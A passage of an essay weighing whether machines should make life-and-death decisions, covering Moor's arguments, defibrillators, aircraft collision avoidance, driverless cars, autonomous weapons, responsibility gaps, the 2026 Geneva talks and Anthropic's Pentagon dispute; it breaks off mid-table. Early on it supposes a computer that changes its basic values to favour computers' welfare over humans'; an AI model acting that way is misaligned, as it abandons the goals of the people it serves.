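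This supports Moor only in part. The experiments covered tasks such as classifying images and predicting house prices, and few resemble a decision to withdraw treatment. They show that the average person doesn't know when to overrule a machine, but a trained specialist with time to think might do better. Still, Moor needed only one possible case to refute the maxim, and the experiments suggest that such cases are fairly common.

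### The choice of basic goals and values

Moor thought people should treat computer decision-making as a means and find out, in each situation, whether it serves their goals better than the alternatives. So the one thing he thought computers should never decide was what our basic goals and values should be, or how to rank them. His examples of basic values include human life and happiness, the reduction of suffering, and the search for truth. We judge everything else by these values and have nothing further to judge them by. A computer that changed them might promote the welfare of computers at the expense of ours and still be doing well by its new standards.

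Moor did not think this prohibition would restrict computers much, because people rarely change their basic goals. But it also covers the ranking of those goals, and decisions about life support often depend on that ranking. Preserving life and reducing suffering are both on Moor's list, and the decision about the woman on the ventilator depends on which matters more in her case. If the software decided which mattered more, it would violate Moor's prohibition.

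Moor concluded that computers should never choose human values and goals. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, a commentary in the journal *Minds and Machines*, the computer ethicist Deborah G. Johnson (2025) suggests that this limit is not possible to maintain, because of the nature of values and the way they are intertwined in computer decision-making.

Doctors use the Wells score to decide which patients need more tests for a possible pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015) report one study of 607 emergency patients, of whom 61 had a clot. With a low cut-off, the score caught 79% of the clots and correctly cleared 57% of the patients without one, while a higher cut-off caught only 59% of the clots but cleared 78% of the other patients.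 The higher cut-off therefore missed about 12 more clots and spared about 115 people unnecessary tests. The score uses the same medical facts in both cases, and whoever picks the cut-off decides how many unnecessary tests are worth doing to find one more clot.

Moor could reply that people should choose the cut-off and the computer should only apply it. That works for the Wells score, because anyone can see the cut-off and argue about it. It works less well for a trained classifier, which may learn from past cases a ranking of values that nobody chose. If doctors in those cases gave up early on elderly patients, a program that learned to copy them would do so too. Johnson's objection is strongest here. It doesn't refute Moor's view that people ought to choose the values, but it shows that keeping to his prohibition takes work and that a hospital could break it without knowing.

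*What machines shouldn't do* takes a stricter position than Moor and would bar machines from making any evaluations. It argues that nobody can say how effective such evaluations are, that machines lack the moral agency to make them, and that existing AI cannot supply the considerations that would justify them. It also holds that a machine that evaluates could change our values. Moor would have rejected a ban on all evaluations, since he thought a computer might one day give outstanding justifications for decisions under fuzzy standards.

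### Formulas against expert judgement

Supporters of delegation can cite a long record of formulas beating experts at prediction. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies comparing the two on outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas consistently did better. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, other clinicians were sceptical of these findings, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman later described the response as "hostility and disbelief".

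*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the studies then available on human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction, which combines data by a fixed formula or procedure, was about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' judgement. Depending on the analysis, mechanical prediction did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. The two were about equal in the rest.

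The usual explanation is that people are good at noticing relevant facts but bad at combining them. A clinician may give the same symptom more weight on Monday than on Friday, but a formula weighs it the same way every time. Hope can also distort a forecast. *Creation of clinical algorithms for decision-making in oncology* notes that doctors' intuitive estimates of how long palliative cancer patients will live are mostly inaccurate and tend to be too optimistic.

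Meehl also gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose an equation predicts with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would disregard the equation. But experts are too quick to think they have found a similar exception. If they overrule the formula too often, they lose more accuracy from the mistaken exceptions than they gain from the justified ones.

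More recent medical evidence is less favourable to formulas. Sanders and colleagues found 31 studies that compared diagnostic prediction rules with doctors' judgement on the same patients, for 13 conditions including blood clots, fractures and appendicitis. In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed similar proportions of cases, though in nine of those 36 the rule raised fewer false alarms. The rule missed more cases in eight comparisons. It missed fewer in the other two, but raised more false alarms in both. Many of the studies also had flaws that probably favoured the rules.

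These findings conflict less than they seem to. Grove and colleagues measured overall accuracy across many kinds of prediction, including psychological ones. Sanders and colleagues looked separately at missed diagnoses and false alarms, and concluded that most of the differences between doctors and rules probably came from different cut-offs. A doctor who is more afraid of missing a clot will order more tests, and calling the rule "better" than this doctor depends on a judgment about how bad a missed clot is.

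A more accurate prediction also may not help the patient. *Systematic review of the effects of care* (Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues, 2017) found 27 randomised studies that compared care with and without a diagnostic rule. Most mainly measured what doctors decided to do, and most had a high or uncertain risk of bias on at least three of the six points the reviewers checked. Hospitals therefore have good evidence that formulas predict many things at least as well as experts do, but much weaker evidence that patients benefit when doctors use the formulas.

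### How a defibrillator decides

Automated external defibrillators, which hang on the walls of many railway stations, already make life-and-death decisions. A defibrillator analyses the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and determines whether an electric shock could help. According to *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest and Use of Automated External Defibrillators*, the devices first appeared in 1979, the year of Moor's paper, though at first almost no one but emergency crews used them.

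Defibrillators mainly treat ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and pumps no blood, so there is no time to fetch a cardiologist. *Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that survival from witnessed fibrillation falls by 10% to 12% for every minute of delay before a shock, or by 3% to 4% if someone gives cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) in the meantime.

The user sticks two pads on the patient's chest, and the defibrillator records the heart's electrical activity through them. Its software determines whether a shock can treat the rhythm. If so, a semi-automatic model tells the user to press a button, while a fully automatic one gives the shock itself. The button gives a person the final say, but a bystander who can't read a heart trace has no basis for disagreeing with the software. Some patients have a defibrillator implanted in the chest, which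 detects dangerous rhythms and shocks the heart without anyone's approval. This is the fourth of the four arrangements at the woman's bedside, and doctors have accepted it for decades.

Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*, tested a device that the Paris Fire Brigade used on 285 patients. Chest compressions disturb the signal, so most devices need the rescuer to stop while they analyse it. This one works in stages:

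1. It analyses five seconds of signal with compressions paused, and advises a shock if the rhythm calls for one.
2. CPR resumes. After about a minute, the device begins to use the results of 16-second analyses that it makes during the compressions.
3. If it detects a treatable rhythm, it asks the rescuer to pause and checks again for five seconds. It then either advises a shock or tells the rescuer to continue.
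4. If it detects none, CPR runs for the full two minutes before the next normal analysis.

The second check matters because the analysis during compressions wrongly detected a treatable rhythm in 13.5% of cases where the heart had no electrical activity. The check caught every one of these errors, but it required an interruption of about ten seconds.

Three emergency physicians then read the recordings to establish the correct answers. The table compares the device's overall results with the American Heart Association's targets.

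| Heart rhythm | Correct response | Required accuracy | Accuracy in Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Shock | Over 90% | 94.9% (657 of 692) |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% | 100% (16 of 16) |
| Other organised rhythms | No shock | Over 95% | 99.3% (1,077 of 1,085) |
| No electrical activity | No shock | Over 95% | 99.7% (617 of 619) |

These results are good, but the study had limits. The manufacturer's staff took part in it. It included only patients for whom the device had advised a shock at the first analysis, so it left out anyone whose fibrillation the device missed at that point. Sixteen normal rhythms are also too few to confirm an accuracy of over 99%, since a device that was right only 90% of the time would get all sixteen right almost one time in five.

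The targets contain a value judgement. They allow up to one missed fibrillation in ten, but no more than one needless shock in a hundred to a normal heart. After a miss, a rescuer can continue CPR and the device checks the rhythm again within minutes, whereas a needless shock can harm someone whose heart was beating. Experts made and published this judgement in advance, and the device applies it, which is the division of labour that Moor wanted. The targets still have gaps, however. *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of cardiac arrest in children, used the general targets because nobody had yet set any for children.

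Direct comparisons with people are harder to find. In a small Danish pilot, Betzer and Lyngby (2016), in *Meeting abstracts from the first European Emergency Medical Services congress*, showed the same 20 heart rhythms to 14 ambulance staff and to a defibrillator. The staff were right 93% of the time and the defibrillator every time, and both took between six and seven seconds. But in a railway station the alternative to the machine is usually an untrained bystander, so the case for the defibrillator there hardly depends on whether it is more accurate than a professional.

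### Collision avoidance and the Überlingen crash

Airliners carry a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out their distance, altitude and how quickly they are approaching. If two aircraft could collide in less than about a minute, the system first warns the pilots to look for the other one. If the danger continues, it gives a command to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. The systems on the two aircraft communicate so that one crew receives an order to climb and the other to descend. In most aircraft, the pilots carry out the command by hand.

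On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich, working alone at two stations, noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later their collision-avoidance system told them to climb, but they followed the controller's instruction and kept descending. The cargo crew also descended, as their own system had told them to. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board, many of them children.

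The controller's instruction might have worked if the cargo plane had stayed level. It failed because the cargo crew were following a command from their collision-avoidance system that he didn't know about, and that command depended on the Russian jet climbing. German investigators found that the international rules were not clear enough about which instruction pilots should follow. The International Civil Aviation Organization then tightened the rules so that pilots must follow the system's commands at once, even if a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

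This is a counterexample to the maxim about overriding. Pilots still hold the controls, but the rules require them to follow the machine even when they or the controller disagree with it. One crash can't show how often human overrides do harm, but the rule exists because the two systems coordinate opposite manoeuvres, so a crew that disobeys makes it dangerous for the other crew to obey.

### Driverless cars

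Moor's hypothetical cars now exist. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo, compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of January 2025, the cars had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The researchers based the human benchmarks on police-reported crashes and mileage data, matched to Waymo's by vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving any injury, an airbag deployment or a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where crashes with a reported injury were 96% less frequent. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more frequent.

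The company conducted the study itself, although it took the crash data from reports that US regulators require. A more basic criticism is that average human driving, the study's baseline, includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers, so a car can beat the average and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver. The average is the right baseline for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, but a careful driver deciding whether to let the car drive might want a different one.

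The distance, 56.7 million miles, was also too short to draw any conclusions about deaths. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would cause only about 0.6 deaths over that distance. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers. If deaths occur at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5% when λn is about 3, which at the human rate means roughly 275 million miles without a death.

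An average can also hide strange mistakes. The post on Practical Ethics accepts that a machine might match or beat people 99.99% of the time, but its concern is the remaining 0.01%. Human errors are fairly predictable and limited, while even simple algorithms can behave bizarrely in unusual circumstances. The post gives the example of two pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book about flies cost $23 million. A software fault can also affect a whole fleet of cars. In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin. One update can correct such a fault in every car, whereas human drivers can't all be corrected at once, but until then every car may repeat it.

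In Moor's example, computers crash less often than people, and accidents rise sharply when people override the computers. The evidence supports the first point but doesn't test the second, because Waymo does not let passengers take the wheel.

### From emergencies to life support

These machines are good evidence that people can reasonably let a computer make life-and-death decisions. It doesn't follow that the ventilator program should have the same power, because the other machines work in circumstances that make delegation much easier.

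Defibrillators and aircraft collision-avoidance systems can be judged by clear standards. A physician can check the heart trace afterwards to see whether the shock was right, and two aircraft either collide or they don't. In the woman's case, only the prognosis can be checked in anything like this way, and that check is incomplete, because once the ventilator stops she will die and nobody will find out whether she would otherwise have lived. Even a perfect intensive-care score would give only her chances of survival and couldn't show that stopping was right.

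They also have only seconds to act, whereas the woman has been on the ventilator for nine days and the hospital can take another afternoon to talk to her family. Moor's argument never depended on speed, as supporters might point out, but the time available affects how good the human alternative is. A defibrillator in a station has to do better than a frightened bystander, while the ventilator program would have to do better than a medical team that can examine the patient repeatedly, question her relatives and ask an ethics committee for advice.

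Finally, nearly everyone affected wants the same thing. Everybody on both aircraft wanted to avoid the collision, so there was no need to ask the passengers. With life support, the goal is often in doubt because patients want different things. The same problem arises with defibrillators, to a lesser extent. If someone who has formally refused resuscitation collapses, the device will still advise a shock, because the refusal doesn't show up in the heart rhythm.

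Withdrawal of life support therefore lacks the time pressure and the shared goal, and only one part of the decision has a clear standard. Driverless cars and defibrillators can't justify letting a machine make this decision, however many lives they save. Neither can autonomous weapons, which some people defend by arguing that soldiers decide badly.

Moor's argument doesn't rule out delegation here, because he allowed that computers could show competence through the quality of their justifications, even where standards are fuzzy. A crash rate doesn't measure that kind of competence, so a hospital would have to test it separately, for example by asking experienced clinicians and bereaved families to judge the program's reasons without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them.

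The case for delegation would be strongest if the patient had settled the question of values herself. Suppose the woman had written, while she was well, that doctors should stop treatment if her chance of leaving hospital ever fell below 5%. Moor's prohibition would not apply to software that used her threshold, because she had already weighed life against suffering. The hospital would still need to know that the estimate was reliable and that she had not changed her mind. It would also have to answer Moor's second question. With days available, it is hard to see what she would gain if a computer stopped the ventilator instead of a doctor who had read her instructions.

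## The case that people must decide however accurate the machine is

Moor wanted test results to determine how much authority a computer gets. His opponents think some decisions belong to people even where a machine would make fewer mistakes. They can accept that software predicts death well and might one day give better reasons than a tired doctor, but they think something would still be wrong if the software stopped the woman's ventilator.

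Most recent arguments for this view are about weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that an autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. It uses sensors and a description of the target that someone specified in advance, so the person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. A drone that a pilot steers from the ground isn't autonomous in this sense, and an autonomous weapon need not contain any AI. In the case of the woman at the bedside, the equivalent is the software that acts alone.

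### Weizenbaum and the informed outsider

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was alarmed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might get some right, but he argued that they would always do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

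1. Whatever intelligence a computer acquires, it remains an outsider to human concerns.
2. An outsider decides on a basis that doesn't suit the human situation, even when the decision happens to be correct.
3. Nobody should accept a decision about a person on such a basis.
4. So computers should not make these decisions, even when they would get them right.

Moor attacked the second premise, which he thought confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. There may be good reasons to deny an outsider power, but an outsider who knows enough can decide well. A visiting physician may make better medical decisions than anyone in the tribe she visits, and a computer that never has a bacterial infection may be very good at deciding how to treat one. Moor also complained that Weizenbaum never explained what he meant by a "basis". If he meant the justifications a computer could give, people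 can read and judge those. Moor could imagine a computer that supported its legal decisions with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. He claimed only that Weizenbaum hadn't shown such a computer to be impossible, not that anyone would build one.

Moor has the stronger argument here, but his medical examples favor it. The physician and her patient both want the infection gone, so she needs little more than the facts. The decision about the woman on the ventilator depends partly on what she would consider a life worth having. An outsider could read everything she ever wrote and still not understand why she dreaded dependence more than death, and perhaps only a mortal creature could. But that would be a reason to expect the machine to make mistakes, and we can test for those. Anyone who thinks people must decide however accurate the machine is needs an objection that would apply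 even to a machine that made no mistakes.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave one argument for leaving the decision to people in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They imagined a racist soldier who enjoys killing people from an ethnic group he hates, but who kills only those any soldier could lawfully kill. Most of us would object to sending him into battle, even though the same people would die if another soldier went. An autonomous weapon feels no hatred, so it is closer to a soldier who feels nothing about killing, but that soldier doesn't kill for the reasons that would justify it either.

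1. The morality of a killing depends partly on the killer's reasons, and not only on who dies.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons, because it cannot recognise anything as counting for or against what it does.
3. So a machine's choice to kill lacks something morally important, even if an ideal soldier would have made the same choice.
4. So there is a moral objection to letting machines make such choices, however well they make them.

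One reply to this argument is that if the weapon can't act for reasons, it is an elaborate tool, and the reasons that matter are those of the people who built it and the commander who launched it, whether excellent or vile. If the weapon is more than a tool and does act by itself, it is less obvious that it can't act for reasons. Michael Robillard made a similar point in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018). Supporters of the argument need a machine that is enough of an agent to make the decision but not enough of one to have reasons for it. Such a machine may be possible, but they have to show that the decision passes from the commander to the machine, and doesn't just come after the commander's own.

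The argument also depends on how much reasons matter. Suppose you need an operation and can choose between two surgeons. One cares deeply about her patients. The other cares only about money, but half as many of his patients die. Most people would choose the second surgeon, even if they thought less of him as a person. The third premise is only that the machine's choice is deficient in one respect, and saving enough lives could outweigh that. So the argument supports an objection to accurate machines but doesn't justify banning them.

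Purves and colleagues also argued that a robot can't reproduce moral judgement because nobody can reduce it to a list of rules. But language models now answer moral questions without anyone having written them such a list, so a machine might match people's verdicts even if moral judgement can't be codified. Purves and colleagues also thought that judgement might require moral imagination or felt experience, and that argument doesn't depend on whether programmers write the rules.

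In *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* (2021), Robert Sparrow drew on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of whoever makes it. If a nurse who has sat with hundreds of dying patients tells a son that it's time to let his mother go, her experience gives her words a force that the same words from a program would lack. This seems right about advice and consolation, but it is less clear that it applies to every decision, since a doctor who follows a patient's explicit written refusal needs no special moral authority.

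### Dignity

The next argument moves from the machine's mind to the person it kills.

1. Every person has a worth that others must respect, even when they may lawfully kill that person.
2. Respecting it means that whoever decides to kill must be able to understand what a human life is, and to hold back.
3. A machine can do neither. It registers a set of sensor readings that match a description.
4. So a machine that decides to kill a person violates that person's dignity, even if a soldier could lawfully have fired the same shot.

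In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), Peter Asaro argued from human rights that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified in that particular case, and that a machine's calculation cannot substitute for this. The following year Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to stop developing autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules. He thought machines, which have neither morality nor mortality, should not have the power of life and death over people.

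The Holy See takes the same position. *Antiqua et nova*, which two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, repeats Pope Francis's demand that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. It also applies the principle to medicine: people, not AI, must make decisions about patients' treatment. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a secular organization, has also urged that life-or-death decisions never be left to machines, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026).

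But ordinary war already fails this test. A gunner who shells a map square doesn't consider the worth of anyone in it. If killing without considering the individual violates dignity, so does artillery fire, yet few of those who want to ban autonomous weapons want to ban howitzers. Pointing out that somebody decided to fire the howitzer doesn't distinguish the two, because somebody also decided to launch the autonomous weapon.

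Suppose soldiers would kill ten civilians in taking a town and autonomous weapons would kill five. The five who would survive if the weapons were used have dignity too, and it would be odd to tell them that they must die so that a person can make the decision.

The law gives the dignity argument some support. A protocol to the weapons convention under which states discuss these systems prohibits using lasers built to blind people permanently. A soldier may still lawfully kill an enemy, although most people would rather be blind than dead. So states sometimes reject a way of harming people because of what it is, regardless of how many people it harms. This makes it reasonable to treat dignity as a real consideration, but the argument alone doesn't establish whether it should prevail over five lives.

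### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) summarises his view that the less people can control or intervene in what a complex machine does, the less anyone can reasonably hold them responsible for it. According to the entry, most accounts of responsibility require that the person had some control over the outcome, could have known the possible consequences, and acted freely.

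Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). His example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have surrendered.

1. It is permissible to kill in war only if someone can fairly take the blame when a killing is wrong.
2. The programmers can't fairly take it if the weapon learns and they could not have predicted what it would do.
3. The commander can't fairly take it if the weapon chose its own target.
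4. The weapon can't take it, because nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
5. So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Moor had already conceded something close to the fourth premise. He thought computers could cause harm through their decisions without being legally or morally responsible for it, and observed that "one cannot sue a computer".

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denied that there is any gap in responsibility. He pointed out that holding someone responsible covers several different practices, such as judging their character, demanding their reasons and imposing a sanction. If one of them doesn't fit the case, another may. A commander who could not have predicted a particular attack can still be asked why he released a weapon whose behavior nobody could predict.

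The history of computing suggests that ignorance of what a machine will do stops being an excuse as people gain experience with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an early programmer who released a worm, a self-copying program, that spread across the internet much faster than he expected. When worms were new, people could reasonably ask whether he had been negligent, but nobody would accept the excuse now. Similarly, an army may fairly plead surprise at what an autonomous weapon did the first time it used one, but that defence would be poor after repeated use.

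Apparent gaps in responsibility often arise because many people share the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims about reliability and inadequate investigation of the early accidents. Investigators found it hard to blame any single person because so many had each done something wrong. Better record-keeping and clearer duties can deal with much of that problem, but they can't help when everyone took proper care and the machine still caused terrible harm.

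In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs accepted that such gaps may occur and asked what is bad about them. People die in storms and from rare reactions to well-tested drugs, and the absence of a culprit doesn't make those deaths worse. It may frustrate relatives who want someone to blame, and it may weaken deterrence, but a state can keep deterrence by making the operator pay for every wrongful death regardless of fault. This seems to me the most damaging reply, though a family who lost someone to a weapon might find the comparison with storms insulting, because someone chose to use the weapon.

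A responsibility gap can open only when the machine gets something wrong. The more accurate the weapon, the fewer wrongful deaths there are for which nobody can take the blame, and a perfect weapon would cause none. The gap is a serious objection to the machines that armies are likely to have, but it doesn't show that people must decide *however* accurate the machine is.

### Arkin's ethical governor

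One objection applies to all four arguments: people may make these decisions worse than machines would. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued this in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Soldiers shoot too early because they fear for their lives, and they take revenge for dead friends. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait until it is sure. It can also combine information from many sensors faster than a person can and report violations that comrades would cover up.

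Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a component that sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon.

1. It checks the proposed attack against prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If the attack breaks even one, the weapon stays silent.
2. It looks for an order that positively requires an attack on this target. Without one, the weapon also stays silent.
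3. It estimates the harm to civilians and to protected buildings, and looks for a weapon and aim that keep the harm in proportion to the military need. If it finds none, it refuses permission to fire.

The robot therefore holds fire by default, which a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier may not do. But the governor depends on information from the rest of the robot. A rule against shooting civilians is useless if the robot mistakes a farmer with a rifle for a fighter. The robot must also recognize when a fighter is trying to surrender, because the laws of war protect him then. The third step is harder still, because there is no common scale for comparing dead civilians with a captured bridge, so someone has to decide how many civilian deaths the bridge would justify.

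Other critics worry about what would happen outside the laboratory. The ICRC warns that the effects of these weapons are difficult to predict and limit, according to Anews, and the UN human rights office fears that armed groups and criminals will obtain weapons that target people. Such groups and criminals have no reason to install an ethical governor. Arkin's best point, that a robot need not fear for its life, also applies to a robot that a person controls from a safe distance.

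As Anews notes, public information often doesn't show how far people were involved in a particular attack. Nobody outside the armed forces can therefore properly test Arkin's claim against the performance of existing weapons. Arkin made the claim conditional, and supported a moratorium until robots could meet the standard. His critics can't assume that people meet it, either. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with an advanced automatic defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and decided to shoot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

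### The negotiations in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a new rule. An expert group had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument before the parties met in Geneva in November 2026. Campaigners wanted the meeting to approve one year of negotiations on a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

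In the early hours of 21 November, the parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the outcome and reminded governments that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before.

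Accounts differ about which countries were the main opponents of a binding instrument. ABC Color names Russia, the United States and Israel. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, relaying a report in *The Guardian*, mostly blames Russia and describes the Americans as reluctant but willing to look for a compromise. It also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement.

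As of December 2026, the general laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically. National policies give armies considerable discretion. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't ban the weapons or specify what level is appropriate.

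The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those that directly target people, and to restrict all others. The first prohibition is about competence, and Moor could support it because it would no longer matter if engineers made the weapons predictable. The second would still apply however well the weapons worked. A treaty that contained only the first would therefore not address the main objection of people who think accuracy could never be enough.

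### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the dispute reached the American courts through a contract. In February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the AI company Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not back down over concerns that the company's products could be used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones.

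Two courts then reached different results. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The vote was two to one.

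Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". Under the broader law, the majority could uphold the exclusion without finding that Anthropic meant any harm. The restrictions that the company builds into its model, Claude, were enough, because they might stop the model from doing work that the Pentagon considered necessary and within the contract.

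Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its supporters included former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians, who told the court that the company's position conforms with Catholic teaching (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that a rehearing was likely because the same court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

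In his public statement of February 2026, Amodei objected that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and he allowed that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. This is Moor's kind of argument, and better models would answer it, so it does not make Anthropic a champion of the view that people must decide. The theologians who supported the company may have been defending a stricter principle than the company holds. The courts' rulings concern whom the Pentagon may exclude from its contracts and do not address whether a machine may decide to kill.

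### From the enemy to the patient

Arguments about one machine may not apply to another. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make this point about military systems, whose uses range from target selection to paperwork, and they expect it to hold in other fields. A missile differs more from a ventilator program than most military systems differ from each other.

Several of the worries about weapons don't really apply in a hospital. The patient isn't trying to deceive the machine's sensors. Armed groups have little use for a program that withdraws life support, and no country will start a war because such programs are cheap. But a hospital has an interest that an army lacks, since each withdrawal frees a bed and saves money. The staff may never consider this, but whoever sets the threshold for withdrawing life support might.

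The greatest difference is consent. An enemy soldier has not agreed to be shot by a machine, but the woman on the ventilator may have asked for exactly what happens to her. If she left a written 5% threshold and agreed that a computer could apply it, it is hard to see how the computer would violate her dignity by doing so, or how refusing to follow her instructions would respect it. *Antiqua et nova* allows no such exception, but the Vatican, which issued it, holds more generally that a person's life is not entirely hers to dispose of, which many patients don't believe.

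When a patient has left no instructions, the dignity argument is at least as strong as in war. A soldier expects the enemy to try to kill him, but a patient has put herself in the care of people who are supposed to be on her side. If treatment stopped because a score crossed a threshold, and nobody made the decision, her daughter could fairly complain that the hospital gave up on her mother without anyone thinking about her, even if every doctor who later read the chart agreed with the result.

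Sparrow's point about who has the standing to say "let her go" also applies better in medicine than in war, because families often ask doctors for their reasons and have to live with the answers, while a soldier's reasons rarely matter much to the person he shoots. The woman's own instructions would again weaken the point, since the reasons would then be hers.

A hospital should be able to prevent a responsibility gap much more easily than an army can. It usually has a record of who knew what, and time before anyone acts to name a doctor who must answer for the decision. If it nevertheless lets the software act alone, it creates a gap that a conversation could have prevented, so Königs's comparison with storms wouldn't do much to excuse it.

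Weizenbaum's objection is strongest when the decision depends on what would count as a good life for this patient, and weakest when it depends on a medical question such as how well her kidneys work. None of the four arguments gives a reason to ignore an accurate prognosis. They concern who should act on it when the patient has left no instructions. In those cases, they are strong enough that a hospital would need to save substantially more lives or prevent substantially more suffering to justify letting the machine decide.

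### What public aversion can show

Most people seem to agree with the critics. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies on driving, law, medicine and war. Participants disliked machines making moral decisions in all four fields, even when the decisions turned out well, partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. The dislike weakened somewhat when the machine only advised or seemed more expert, but it was hard to eliminate.

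Those studies predate the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people now use. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer survey, covering 100 uses of AI. The 589 participants matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each rated 12 uses on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), so about 70 people rated each use. They also ticked which of five qualities applied to each use they rated. The table gives the average rating of seven uses on which lives may depend and, for three of the qualities, the share of participants who ticked each one.

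| What the AI does | Acceptability | Risky | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes decisions about launching nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94% | 62% | 64% |
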